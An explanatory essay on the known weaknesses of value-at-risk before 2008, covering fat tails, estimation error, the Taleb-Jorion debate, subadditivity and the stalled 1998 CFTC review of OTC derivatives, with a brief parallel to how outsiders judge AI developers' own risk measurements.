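# Value-at-risk and derivatives oversight before 2008: the known weaknesses, the blocked reform, and what they imply for AI risk assurance

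## What value-at-risk measures, and what banks and regulators used it for

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a statistical estimate of how much money a portfolio could lose over a set period. Large banks built firm-wide versions of it in the 1980s to track their trading. During the 1990s it became the standard measure of market risk, the risk of losing money when prices, interest rates or exchange rates move. From 1998 regulators also let banks use their own VaR models to calculate part of their required capital. In 2007 and 2008 several of those banks lost far more on their trading positions than their models had indicated was likely.

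Banks in those years also traded more and more over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are privately negotiated contracts whose value depends on some other price or event. The banks that dealt in these contracts used VaR to judge how much risk they were taking. No US agency oversaw the OTC derivatives market as a whole. In 1998 one agency tried to open a review of it, but other parts of the government stopped the attempt.

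### An amount, a period and a probability

Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, define value-at-risk (VaR) as the loss that a portfolio should have only an x percent chance of exceeding over the next t days. They add that the figure is meaningless to anyone who does not know x and t.

Suppose a $100 million portfolio has daily returns that follow the normal (bell) curve, with an average of roughly zero and a standard deviation, or sigma, of 1%, which is $1 million. On that curve 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 sigma below the average, so the one-day 99% VaR is about $2.33 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Risk managers call such a day an exception.

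If the bank chooses a probability of 5% instead, the multiplier falls to 1.65 and the VaR to $1.65 million. A longer period raises the VaR. When each day's return is independent of the last, sigma grows with the square root of the number of days, so the ten-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million × √10, or about $7.4 million. The calculation also assumes that the bank holds the same positions for all ten days, which a trading desk rarely does.

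Firms set VaR at different probability levels. Linsmeier and Pearson report that J.P. Morgan's published system used 5% while the oil company Mobil used 0.3%. Glasserman (1999) records in *Value at Risk (A)* that Chase used a one-day loss with a 1 in 100 chance, and quotes a 1996 Goldman Sachs research report that set the line at a loss the firm should expect on one day a year. The Goldman researchers regarded this loss as "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable" rather than a worst case. Chase similarly told shareholders that VaR covered everyday conditions and that the bank relied on stress tests, which estimate losses under extreme scenarios, for abnormal ones. So at least some of the firms that used VaR most heavily publicly described it as marking where ordinary losses end.

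### Three ways to calculate it

Every method begins by reducing the portfolio to a limited set of market factors. Linsmeier and Pearson work through a single contract under which a US company will pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days. Its value today depends on the dollar-pound exchange rate and the three-month dollar and pound interest rates. A large bank's portfolio may depend on several hundred such factors. The methods differ in how they estimate how these factors might change by tomorrow.

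The variance-covariance method takes the normal curve as given. The analyst estimates from past data the sigma of each factor and the correlations between them, and combines these into one sigma for the whole portfolio. For two holdings with dollar sigmas *a* and *b* and correlation ρ, the formula is

σ² = a² + b² + 2ρab.

Suppose the $100 million portfolio consists of two $50 million holdings, each with a daily sigma of 1%, or $0.5 million. If they always move together (ρ = 1), the 99% VaR stays at $2.33 million. If they move independently (ρ = 0), it drops to $1.65 million, so the estimated correlation alone can reduce measured risk by nearly a third. In Linsmeier and Pearson's example, the portfolio sigma is about $52,500, and the one-day 95% VaR is 1.65 times that, or $86,625. The method is quick, but it handles options poorly because it assumes that an option's value moves in proportion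 to the underlying price, which it does not.

Historical simulation does not use a bell curve. The analyst takes the actual percentage changes in the factors on each of, say, the last 100 business days, applies each day's changes to today's portfolio, and ranks the 100 hypothetical gains and losses. For the same currency contract, these ranged from a gain of $212,050 to a loss of $143,207. The fifth-largest loss, $97,230, is the 95% VaR, about 12% higher than the first method gave for the same day. The method assumes that tomorrow will resemble the chosen window, so a calm 100 days yields a low VaR. It also cannot produce a daily loss worse than the worst one in the window.

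In Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst picks a probability distribution for the factors, has a computer draw thousands of random changes from it, revalues the portfolio for each draw and reads off the percentile. The method works well for options. The analyst can also use a distribution other than the normal curve, but may choose a poor one. The simulation is slow for large portfolios, and Linsmeier and Pearson thought it the hardest of the three methods to explain to senior managers.

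All three methods depend on past data, and their example of how this can go wrong is the Thai baht. Before July 1997 the baht and the Japanese yen had moved closely together against the dollar. An investor who had bought baht and sold yen would have had a very low VaR by any of the methods, because gains on one side had reliably offset losses on the other. When the baht collapsed, the position would have lost heavily. A stress test could have revealed this risk, but only if a risk manager had first judged that a collapse was worth considering.

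Differences in software added to the uncertainty. Holton's *History of Value-at-Risk* (2002) describes a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel asked eleven vendors to calculate VaR for the same portfolios, using the same method and input data. The standard deviation of the results was 1% of the median for currency forwards and 21% for interest rate swaps. Holton considered this a matter for ordinary software validation, which seems fair, but two firms with identical swaps could still have reported figures a fifth apart.

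### Why banks wanted one number

Demand for VaR came from changes in what banks traded. Exchange rates began to float after 1971, and interest rates swung widely. Currency futures followed in 1972, currency swaps in the early 1980s, and then a growing private market in options. Holton stresses that these changes moved decisions that multiplied risk from the top of the organisation to individual traders, any of whom might change the firm's exposure a hundred times a day.

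Each desk measured that exposure in its own way, and nobody could add up the results. A trader's *delta*, for example, is the change in a position's value for a small move in the underlying price, and the sum of a crude oil delta and a yen delta is meaningless. VaR expresses both risks as a dollar loss at the same probability and uses the correlations between them to allow for the chance that one offsets the other.

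J.P. Morgan built its firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s. Each day, trading units e-mailed their deltas for several hundred factors, and the bank combined these with a table of standard deviations and correlations that it updated quarterly. From 1990, the resulting VaR went into a report for the 4:15 p.m. Treasury meeting and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. The bank also replaced traders' cumbersome limits on the face value of positions with VaR limits.

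The idea was older than the bank's system. In 1980 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its capital rule for securities firms so that the required capital would cover, with 95% confidence, the losses from a 30-day liquidation. Holton calls this a rudimentary VaR measure and notes that securities firms soon adapted it for their own use.

J.P. Morgan's larger contribution was to publicise the method. At a client conference in 1993 Till Guldimann, who had helped to design the bank's system, arranged a demonstration, and clients asked to buy the system. The bank did not sell software, so it gave the method away. It launched RiskMetrics in October 1994. The release included a fifty-page technical document and free data on about twenty markets, according to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001). The launch was well timed. Orange County in California announced losses the same year that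 would reach $1.7 billion, and in February 1995 a single trader's unauthorised positions brought down Barings, a British bank founded in 1762.

In Holton's view, RiskMetrics was not a technical advance, since it mostly described what dealers already did. But it introduced one method to thousands of people who had never used any, and that method relied on the normal curve, which understates how often very large losses occur. Glasserman points out that J.P. Morgan warned from the start against using the method on portfolios with options.

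VaR had advantages over the older capital rules, which charged a fixed percentage for each type of asset, perhaps 2% for one kind of loan and 8% for another, and added up the charges. Glasserman noted that VaR gave credit for diversification, moved with market conditions and had the same meaning for a swap as for a share. Though he did not think it was the last word, he thought it was a step in the right direction, and many of its later critics would have agreed.

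### Capital and leverage

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses, chiefly the money its owners have put in. Leverage is total assets divided by the owners' capital. A bank that funds $100 of assets with $96 of borrowing and $4 from its owners has leverage of 25, and a 4% fall in the value of its assets leaves the owners with nothing.

Regulators set a minimum level of capital because other people bear part of the cost when a bank fails. Holton gives the standard reasoning that deposit insurance prevents runs by assuring depositors they will get their money back, but also removes their reason to check whether the bank is sound, so a regulator has to check for them. Banks would often rather hold less capital because it is costly to them.

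The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central banks and supervisors from the main financial countries set it up after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 with payments to foreign banks outstanding. Its standards have no legal force until member countries write them into their own rules. The committee's 1988 accord dealt with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. A 1996 amendment, in effect from 1998, added market risk and allowed a bank to calculate the capital charge for it from its own VaR model if its supervisor approved.

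Banks now used VaR for two conflicting purposes. A bank wants an accurate figure when it uses VaR to restrain its own traders, but a low figure saves it money when VaR sets its required capital. In *The Value of Value at Risk*, published in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York journal the year the rule took effect, Danielsson, de Vries and Jørgensen (1998) argued that better methods existed but the regulations gave banks a reason to keep using ones that underestimated the risk.

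### Derivatives, margin and clearing

The common derivatives are forwards, futures, options and swaps. A forward or future sets the price today for a later purchase. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, typically fixed-rate interest for floating-rate interest.

The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate those payments. On a swap with a notional amount of $100 million, if the fixed rate is 5% and the floating rate turns out to be 6%, one side owes the other $1 million for the year. The parties never exchange the $100 million, so notional totals in the trillions overstate the amount at risk in most swaps. But the seller of a credit default swap, who pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults, may owe close to the full notional amount.

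Exchange-traded derivatives have standard terms and public prices. A clearing house acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, so neither side depends on the other's solvency. It protects itself by collecting margin, which is collateral that each side posts at the outset and tops up daily if the price moves against it. In the 1990s, the two parties to an OTC derivative usually dealt with each other directly and posted whatever margin they had agreed on, which might be none. If one failed, the other bore the loss.

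Margin creates a risk of its own because it must be paid in cash immediately. MG Refining and Marketing, the US subsidiary of a German industrial group, had promised customers oil over the long term and hedged those promises with futures and short-term swaps. When the hedges lost money, the company had to pay the losses at once, while any matching gains on the delivery contracts would have come in only over years. Early in 1994 a group of 150 banks had to rescue the company. Linsmeier and Pearson concluded that, whatever the merits of the hedge, the company had no plan for finding the cash.

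### Who regulated what

Many agencies regulate US finance, and *Who Regulates Whom?* (Labonte, 2023) notes that others have called the system fragmented. Four bodies matter here. The Federal Reserve is the central bank and also supervises many banks and the companies that own them. The Treasury is the government's finance ministry and speaks for the administration on financial legislation. The SEC, which Congress created in 1934, regulates the markets in shares and bonds and the firms that deal in them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and is by far the smallest of the four.

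According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, amendments in 1974 gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction, with some exceptions, over derivatives of every kind. Yet no agency comprehensively oversaw the OTC market that grew up in the 1980s, although the Federal Reserve could examine banks that dealt in swaps.

In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers that he had great difficulty seeing why so many borrowers in a market of several trillion dollars wanted to swap one form of interest payment for another. "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is," he said.

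### What remained to be decided

By the time banks began to set their capital with VaR models, some critics had shown that the measure gave inconsistent answers, others thought the concept itself was flawed, and others feared that firms with similar models would all sell at once. In 1997 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had called the "fat-tailed problem", in which extreme outcomes occur more often than the normal curve implies, one of the biggest in evaluating risk. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued that risk models of this kind were not a suitable basis for regulation.

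Published criticism of VaR does not establish what regulators knew, or what they should have done about it. Danielsson, one of the critics, accepted that the models were reliable in stable periods and useful inside a bank. In 2002, Holton thought it was an open question whether the wide use of VaR added to the risks it was meant to measure. The critics look more obviously right in hindsight than they could have at the time.

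A remedy also had to be available, and one regulator had at least begun to look for one for derivatives. In May 1998 the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) invited public comment on how the agency should treat the private market. Within weeks the Treasury had offered draft legislation to stop the agency from acting, according to the CFTC chair's statement to a Senate committee, *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998).

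The question is partly whether the people in charge knew of the weaknesses, whether they could have acted on them, and if so, why they didn't. A similar question arises today in AI. Developers justify releasing new systems partly by measuring how risky those systems are, and outsiders again have to decide how far to rely on figures from a party with a stake in the result.

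## Fat tails: how the normal curve understates large losses

A distribution has fat tails when extreme outcomes are far more common than on a normal curve with the same average and sigma. Daily changes in the prices of shares, currencies and commodities have fat tails, and economists had published evidence of this for decades before banks adopted VaR. The variance-covariance method, which J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics popularized, does not account for fat tails.

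### Two curves with the same sigma

The two kinds of curve differ in how quickly the probability of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. The height of the normal curve at x sigma is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so each further sigma cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. On a fat-tailed curve the probability eventually follows a power law:

P(loss > x) ≈ a·x^(−α)

Here *a* sets the scale, and a smaller tail index α means a fatter tail. With α = 4, doubling the size of a large loss divides its probability by about 16, however large the loss. On the normal curve, going from 2 to 4 sigma divides the probability by about 700, and going from 4 to 8 sigma divides it by about 50 billion.

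Statisticians often describe fat-tailed data with the Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a setting called degrees of freedom. The setting equals the tail index, as Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, point out. Danielsson and de Vries (1997), in *Value-At-Risk and Extreme Returns*, chose four degrees of freedom for their simulations because the tails then resemble those of typical returns. A Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom has a variance of ν/(ν − 2), which is 2 when ν = 4, so dividing it by √2 gives a curve with a sigma of 1. With 250 trading days in a year, the two curves give these frequencies:

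| Daily loss larger than | Normal curve | Student-t, four degrees of freedom, same sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | one day in 6 | one day in 9 |
| 2 sigma | one day in 44 | one day in 42 |
| 3 sigma | once in 3 years | once in 7 months |
| 4 sigma | once in 126 years | once in 20 months |
| 5 sigma | once in 14,000 years | once in 4 years |

Moderate losses are rarer on the fat-tailed curve than on the normal curve. The two nearly agree at 2 sigma and diverge beyond that. For a $100 million portfolio with a daily sigma of $1 million, switching from the normal curve to the Student-t lowers the 95% VaR from $1.65 million to $1.51 million but raises the 99% VaR by 14%, from $2.33 million to $2.65 million. The bank's estimated chance of losing more than $5 million in a day rises about 3,700-fold.

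### What economists had published by 1998

Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician, proposed in 1900 that successive price changes are independent draws from a normal curve. Mandelbrot's *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963) credits the American economist Wesley Mitchell with first noticing, in 1915, that real price changes do not fit a normal curve, and two studies from the 1920s with proving it. Histograms of price changes show more tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal curve with the same variance, so the curve is lower and flatter in the middle than the data.

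Mandelbrot's own evidence came from daily changes in cotton prices from 1900 onwards. He recalculated their variance as each new day came in, and it kept jumping, even over a sample that was very large by the standards of economics. It would have settled down if the changes had followed a normal curve. He proposed replacing the normal curve with a family of curves whose tail index is below 2. These curves have infinite variance, so sigma does not exist and a VaR of "2.33 sigma" has no meaning.

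Mandelbrot's 1963 model went further than most later researchers would go. Mandelbrot (2001) described it as a success for cotton, some other commodities, some securities and some interest rates. But Danielsson and Zhou, using US shares since 1926, found an average tail index of 3.31, with individual shares between 1.71 and 5.78. At an index of 3 or 4, sigma exists but is a poor guide to extremes. Researchers disagreed about how fat the tails were, but both positions were inconsistent with the normal curve.

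Danielsson and de Vries explained why a method that works on most days fails on the worst ones. A curve fitted to all the data mainly reflects ordinary days, because nearly all days are ordinary. The few extreme days, which VaR is meant to measure, hardly affect the fit. Between 1987 and 1996, the worst daily falls in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were 23%, 8.6%, 7.0% and 6.3%. Even a Student-t curve with four degrees of freedom and a sigma of 1% would produce a 23% fall only about once in 1,500 years.

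Their remedy was to use historical simulation for ordinary losses and fit a power law to the largest ones alone. The analyst ranks the losses over T days, takes the M largest, estimates α from them, and then extends the tail outwards from the next-largest loss, X:

loss exceeded with probability p = X·(M / (T·p))^(1/α)

Suppose the 21st-largest loss in 1,000 days is 2% and the 20 larger losses give a tail exponent of α = 4. The daily loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded is then 2% × 20^(1/4), or 4.2%. The same formula can estimate losses rarer than any in the data, which plain historical simulation cannot do.

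*The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998), published in January 1998 in *Risk*, a magazine that bankers read, tested both methods on 500 random portfolios of seven US shares over 1,000 days between 1993 and 1996. At the 95% level, where 50 exceptions were expected, the variance-covariance method gave 52 on average and the tail method gave 43. At 99%, where 10 were expected, they gave 16 and 8. At 99.95%, where 0.5 were expected, the variance-covariance method gave 3.6, seven times too many, and the tail method gave 0.6. The tail method was therefore worse at 95% but much better at the extreme. The abstract of the journal version, *Value-at-risk and extreme returns* (Danielsson and de Vries, 2000), likewise reports that RiskMetrics was best at the 95% level but badly underestimated the rarest losses.

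This roughly matches the table above. J.P. Morgan's published system used the 5% level, near the point where the two curves cross, so a bank that checked its model there would have found little wrong with it. Danielsson and de Vries noted that losses at that level occur about once in 20 days and are small enough for any financial institution to handle.

Senior officials knew of the problem too. In his 1997 remark about fat tails, Alan Greenspan described the problem as "really creating very large conceptual difficulties". He was speaking at a central bankers' symposium, months before the rule that let banks use their own VaR models came into force. Danielsson and colleagues quoted the remark in the New York Fed's journal in 1998.

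### How standard models did in the 1990s

In 2000, Danielsson reported a fairer test, which used many kinds of asset and included models better than the plain normal one. His data covered two share indices, the shares of Microsoft and Amazon, two exchange rates, US government bonds, gold and oil. He compared historical simulation, a tail-fitting method and two versions of GARCH, one with a normal curve and one with a Student-t. GARCH raises its estimate of sigma after turbulent days and then gradually lowers it. Each day he estimated each model on the previous 300, 1,000 or 2,000 days, forecast the next day's VaR and recorded what happened. This gave about 2,500 forecasts for each asset over the 1990s.

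He scored the results with a violation ratio, the number of exceptions divided by the number the model predicted, so a perfect score is 1. He gives the range for normal GARCH at the 99% level as 0.37 to 2.18, although the highest ratio he tabulates for it is 2.25, for Microsoft shares. RiskMetrics is a restricted version of the same model and, in his view, could only do worse.

The better curves helped less than one might hope. Danielsson treated anything between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. His published results cover six assets and three window lengths, which gives eighteen results for each method. Normal GARCH fell within the acceptable range twice, the Student-t version and the tail method five times each, and historical simulation six times. Every method overstated the risk of US bonds and understated that of Microsoft. Danielsson called the survey a best case for the models, which forecast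 single assets and so did not have to estimate correlations. He added that a skilled modeller working on one position could do much better than these off-the-shelf versions.

The forecasts were also unstable. In late 1997 Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell by more than 15% in a day and soon afterwards rose by 18%. The GARCH estimate of one-day VaR reached 19% and took over a month to settle. Most of that jump came from the rebound, because in this model a large gain raises the estimate as much as a loss of the same size. Danielsson found it common for a VaR figure to double overnight and then fall back, which is awkward for a bank that uses it to set traders' limits. He had heard that some banks smoothed the figures by ad hoc means.

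### Short windows and missing panics

In a historical simulation with 250 days of data, the two or three worst days determine the 99% VaR. Danielsson and de Vries plotted this estimate for the S&P 500 using 500-day and 1,000-day windows and found that it could jump when one or two days entered or left the window. They knew of no rule for choosing the right window.

Danielsson and Zhou (2017) measured this uncertainty by resampling the returns on US shares. With 300 days of data, the 99% confidence interval for a 99% VaR ran from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. A reported VaR of $2.33 million would then be compatible with anything from about $1.5 million to $3.5 million. That range is much wider than the gap between the normal and Student-t figures. Twenty years of data narrowed the interval to between 0.84 and 1.20. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, had already set out how to calculate the estimation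 error in VaR, and still called VaR an indispensable tool.

Lengthening the window sometimes worked in Danielsson's survey. For oil, going from 300 to 2,000 days improved the Student-t model's ratio from 1.38 to 1.04. But it worsened historical simulation's ratio from 1.17 to 0.35, probably because old, violent price swings stayed in the window for years.

A data window does not help if it contains no panic. In October 1999 Greenspan told a conference organised by a US bank regulator that distributions estimated over calm periods would understate extreme price movements (Greenspan 1999, *Measuring Financial Risk in the Twenty-first Century*). He thought the true distribution had a "secondary peak" of probability far out on the loss side, for the days when investors lose confidence and sell everything at once. An analyst who fits a smooth curve to calm data cannot find this peak, however fat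 the curve's tails.

Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted risk managers to stress-test their assumptions and hold somewhat larger reserves, which would look wasteful almost all the time, as fire insurance does. He publicly described both the defect and this remedy nine years before the crisis, but he offered the remedy as advice and proposed no rule.

### Correlations that rise when markets fall

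Panics also weaken diversification. Danielsson cites a 1994 study by Erb, Harvey and Viskanta of monthly returns on national share markets. The correlation between the US and German markets was 8.6% in months when both rose, 52% in months when both fell, and 35% over the whole period. Sorting months by outcome itself distorts the correlation, but on a symmetrical curve it would distort rising and falling months equally, so the gap is evidence that the two markets move together more closely when they fall.

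The effect on VaR grows with the number of holdings. For n equal holdings, each with the same sigma and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

portfolio sigma² = sigma² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With 100 holdings and a sigma of 1% each, a correlation of 0.35 gives a portfolio sigma of 0.60%. Raising the correlation to 0.52 gives 0.72%, and the VaR rises by a fifth. An analyst with data only from rising markets would estimate a correlation of 0.086 and a portfolio sigma of 0.31%, less than half the 0.72% figure.

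Danielsson and de Vries studied seven large US shares from 1990 to 1996 and found that extreme moves seldom coincided. None of the shares had an extreme move on 1,558 of the 1,771 trading days, and more than one did on only 28 days. They concluded that extreme moves were not strongly correlated. That was true of their sample, but those seven years included nothing like the crash of October 1987.

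### From one day to ten

Regulators wanted VaR over ten days, in case a bank could not sell its positions quickly. A year of data holds only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to measure a 1-in-100 loss directly, and Danielsson put the minimum at 3,000 days. The rules therefore let banks estimate ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten, or 3.16.

The square-root-of-time rule scales sigma correctly if daily returns are independent and all have the same variance. Scaling a percentile also requires the ten-day curve to have the same shape as the one-day curve, which it does if the daily returns are also normal. Actual returns have fat tails, and turbulent days cluster, so the variance changes over time and depends on earlier returns.

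It is hard to tell whether the square-root rule overstates or understates ten-day risk. The rule multiplies one-day VaR by 3.16. If returns are independent and fat-tailed, the right multiplier for sufficiently extreme losses is 10^(1/α). An α of 4 gives 1.78, so the rule overstates the risk. Mandelbrot had published the general version of this law in 1963, but his α was below 2, where the rule understates the risk. An α of 1.7, for example, gives 3.87. Danielsson thought that for a one-day VaR of $1 million, a ten-day figure of $1.5 million or $6 million was as plausible as the rule's $3.2 million. Risk managers told him they understood this and used the rule because regulators demanded a ten-day number.

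Danielsson and colleagues criticized the rule, but they thought it probably required banks to hold too much capital. They wanted regulators to reduce the factor of three by which they multiplied a bank's value-at-risk figure, arguing that such a large fixed factor gave banks little reason to adopt better models.

### Taleb and Jorion

The best-known quarrel over VaR began with a magazine interview. In Derivatives Strategy's *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), Taleb, an options trader, called VaR charlatanism because it was presented as a measure of the risk of rare events, which he thought nobody could measure. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who had written a textbook on VaR, defended it. Taleb (1997) replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* that they agreed on many core points and differed mainly in their conclusion. Taleb wanted banks to suspend VaR in its current form, while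 Jorion wanted them to supplement it with other methods.

Jorion had argued that daily volatility, or sigma, can be estimated much more precisely than the average daily return. Taleb answered that volatility changed too much to forecast, and that the errors multiplied with every security added to a portfolio. He had often seen moves of 7 sigma or more in portfolios of 75 securities, even in quiet markets. Jorion's comparison is correct, since average returns are notoriously hard to estimate, but it does not show that estimates of volatility are good enough to support a claim about the worst 1% of days. Danielsson's results suggest that they often weren't.

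Taleb argued that market history had already shown the model to be wrong. He listed seven years between 1985 and 1995 and mentioned moves of 7 to 30 standard deviations. Under the normal curve, a daily loss of 7 standard deviations should happen about once in 3 billion years, so when one happens, it is sensible to conclude that the curve is wrong. This argument is sound against the normal curve but much weaker against the Student-t with four degrees of freedom, under which such a loss happens about once in 14 years. A defender of VaR could have switched curves.

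Taleb had anticipated this, and he compared adding fatter tails after each disaster to the Maginot line, a defence built for the previous war. In the interview he had suggested that tails might look fat because the process that generates prices keeps changing. If so, no fixed curve would be right for long, which I think is his deepest objection. Greenspan made a similar point about panics, but concluded that banks should keep using their models and test them harder.

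Taleb and VaR's defenders also disagreed about the purpose of risk management. Defenders said that VaR worked on average. Taleb thought a risk manager's job was to keep the firm alive, and he quoted a trader's rule: "Never cross a river because it is on average 4 feet deep." He accepted that VaR might capture the risk of common events, but said those events did not matter. A bank that used VaR to compare its trading desks would have disagreed, because it wanted to compare their everyday losses.

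The two sides also disagreed about whether a flawed number is better than none. Taleb said a pilot with a faulty altimeter will crash, while a pilot without one will look out of the window. Firms that cleared options trades had once watched how many options each trader had sold. When they switched to statistical monitoring, he said, traders built up huge positions in options that would lose money if the market fell, and these helped speed up the 1987 crash. Jorion's side argued that VaR would have exposed the dangers in Orange County's portfolio before its losses. Taleb replied that a clerk with an abacus could have spotted the county's leverage.

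Taleb's and Jorion's recommendations were closer than their language suggested. Taleb wanted managers to use less leverage and to list what the firm would lose at particular prices, without attaching probabilities. Such lists amount to stress tests, which Jorion also wanted. The remaining question was whether people who had a VaR figure would keep watching for risks it missed. Taleb argued from experience, and neither man offered data. Taleb also predicted that bankers would use VaR as an alibi and call their losses unforeseeable, and in 2007 a senior banker did describe market moves as 25-standard-deviation events.

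### The curve or the measure

Five years after the exchange, Jorion tested several versions of VaR in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*. He used daily data from 1980 to 2001 for US shares, US government bonds and the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, about 5,050 days for each. Every model used the previous 250 days to forecast a 99% VaR, so an accurate model should have had exceptions on 1% of days.

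| Model | US shares | US bonds | Mark/dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.52% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| Normal, with RiskMetrics weighting | 1.74% | 1.98% | 2.07% |
| Student-t | 1.11% | 1.08% | 1.21% |
| Historical simulation | 1.17% | 0.78% | 0.92% |

Losses exceeded the normal model's VaR 50% to 90% more often than they should have. Weighting recent days more heavily, as RiskMetrics did, produced even more of these exceptions. The Student-t and historical models had exception rates close enough to the expected 1% for chance to explain the difference. Jorion's paper defended VaR against the charge that it destabilised markets, but its results confirmed what critics had said about the normal curve.

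Using the better curve, the Student-t, would also have added little to required capital, which would have risen roughly in line with VaR. The average Student-t VaR was about 12% above the normal one in all three markets, close to the 14% that the theoretical curves imply.

Exceptions should be scattered at random, but they still bunched together under the Student-t curve. For US shares, Jorion's measure of bunching was 84 for the normal model and 73 for the Student-t, and anything above 25 indicated a problem. A bank using the Student-t would have had the right number of exceptions over twenty years, but many would have come in quick succession, because a 250-day average responds slowly when markets turn.

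The definition of VaR does not assume any particular distribution of returns. Danielsson illustrates this with two invented assets. The first has normal returns, a sigma of 1 and a 99% VaR of 2. The second has a sigma of only 0.7, but occasional large losses give it a VaR of 7. An investor comparing sigmas would choose the second asset as safer, but would avoid it after measuring VaR properly. Calculating VaR from sigma, as the variance-covariance method does, would repeat the mistake.

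So the normal curve was the faulty part of a one-day 99% VaR, and Jorion was right that banks could have repaired it with methods already in print. The repair would have done much less for a bank worried about its survival. Replacing the normal curve with the Student-t changes the 99% VaR on the $100 million portfolio by only $0.32 million, but it changes the expected frequency of a loss above $5 million from once in 14,000 years to once in four years. If a bank reported only VaR, its directors would have seen the $0.32 million change but not the losses beyond the 99th percentile.

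## What one percentile hides: losses beyond VaR, diversification and gaming

Replacing the normal curve with a fatter-tailed one gives a better estimate of where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but VaR is still only one point on the curve. Even if a bank knew the exact probability of every loss it could make tomorrow, its 99% VaR would be the same whether the losses beyond that point were slightly larger or ruinous. Danielsson gave the example of a bank with a VaR of $1 million, whose largest possible loss could be $1.1 million or $100 million.

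Because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its percentile, a bank's VaR can rise when the bank spreads its money across more borrowers, and a trader can lower the reported figure while making the worst losses larger.

### Two bonds

If a bond has a 0.7% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing, its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. If an investor holds two such bonds from unrelated borrowers, the chance that neither defaults is 0.993 × 0.993, or 98.6%, which leaves a 1.4% chance of losing at least $100. That is more than 1%, so the VaR of the pair is $100.

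Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. For one bond, that 1% consists of the 0.7% of outcomes in which it defaults and 0.3% in which it doesn't, so the average loss is $70. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.0049% of outcomes and exactly one defaults in the rest of the worst 1%, so the average loss is just over $100.

| Position | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
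|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.7% | $0 | $70 |
| Two bonds, different borrowers | 1.4% | $100 | $100.49 |
| Two bonds, same borrower | 0.7% | $0 | $140 |

Both two-bond positions lose $1.40 on average. An investor who compares them by VaR will lend everything to one borrower, while an investor who uses expected shortfall will diversify. A trader with a VaR limit of $50 could buy a thousand bonds from the first borrower but not one from each of the two borrowers.

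Raising the confidence level shifts the problem to bonds that are less likely to default. At 99.5%, each bond has a VaR of $100 and so does the pair, which is sensible, but bonds with a 0.4% chance of default would show the same anomaly. The seller of a credit default swap is in much the same position as the holder of such a bond, earning a small steady income but facing a rare large loss.

### When VaR adds up

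*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) listed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Adding $1 million of cash to a portfolio should lower its risk by $1 million. Doubling every position should double the risk. A portfolio that never does worse than another should not have a higher risk. Finally, the risk of a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts, a property called subadditivity, which the paper summed up as "a merger does not create extra risk."

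VaR has the first three properties but, as the two bonds show, it can fail the fourth. A bank that sets a VaR limit for each desk therefore cannot assume that the firm's total VaR is at most the sum of those limits. Expected shortfall is always subadditive. Each desk's average loss on the firm's worst 1% of days is at most its average loss on its own worst 1%, so the firm's expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of the desks' shortfalls.

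Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, noted that VaR is subadditive when returns follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal or the multivariate Student-t. If average returns are zero, the VaR of any portfolio is then a fixed multiple of its sigma, such as 2.33 for the normal. In the formula σ² = a² + b² + 2ρab, the correlation ρ cannot exceed 1, so the portfolio's sigma cannot exceed a + b, the sum of the sigmas of its two parts. Fat tails alone therefore do not stop VaR from being subadditive. It fails to be subadditive for the bonds because their losses are lopsided and come all at once.

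The 2001 response warned that VaR is not subadditive for the non-elliptical risks that banks face. Daníelsson later narrowed that criticism considerably. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (2005), which he wrote with Jorgensen and colleagues, proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail whenever the assets' losses jointly follow a power law with a tail index α above 1. With two independent assets, for example, a very large combined loss almost always comes from one asset alone, so it is about twice as likely as the same loss on a single asset. The VaR of the pair is therefore 2^(1/α) times the VaR of one. With α = 4 that factor is 1.19, well below the limit of 2 for subadditivity. It reaches 2 only when α falls to 1, and most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5.

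They also simulated pairs of assets at the 95% and 99% levels and found that violations were frequent at α = 1 but negligible or absent above it. They concluded that nobody needed to give up VaR solely because it can violate subadditivity. This is the best defence of VaR on this point, and it is convincing for a portfolio of large shares.

They made an exception for assets that hardly move and then jump, such as pegged currencies, short-term risky bonds and some options. They thought these cases were easy to spot and wanted risk models to treat them separately. The Thai baht was such an asset before July 1997, however, and a trader who wants a low VaR has an incentive to seek out others.

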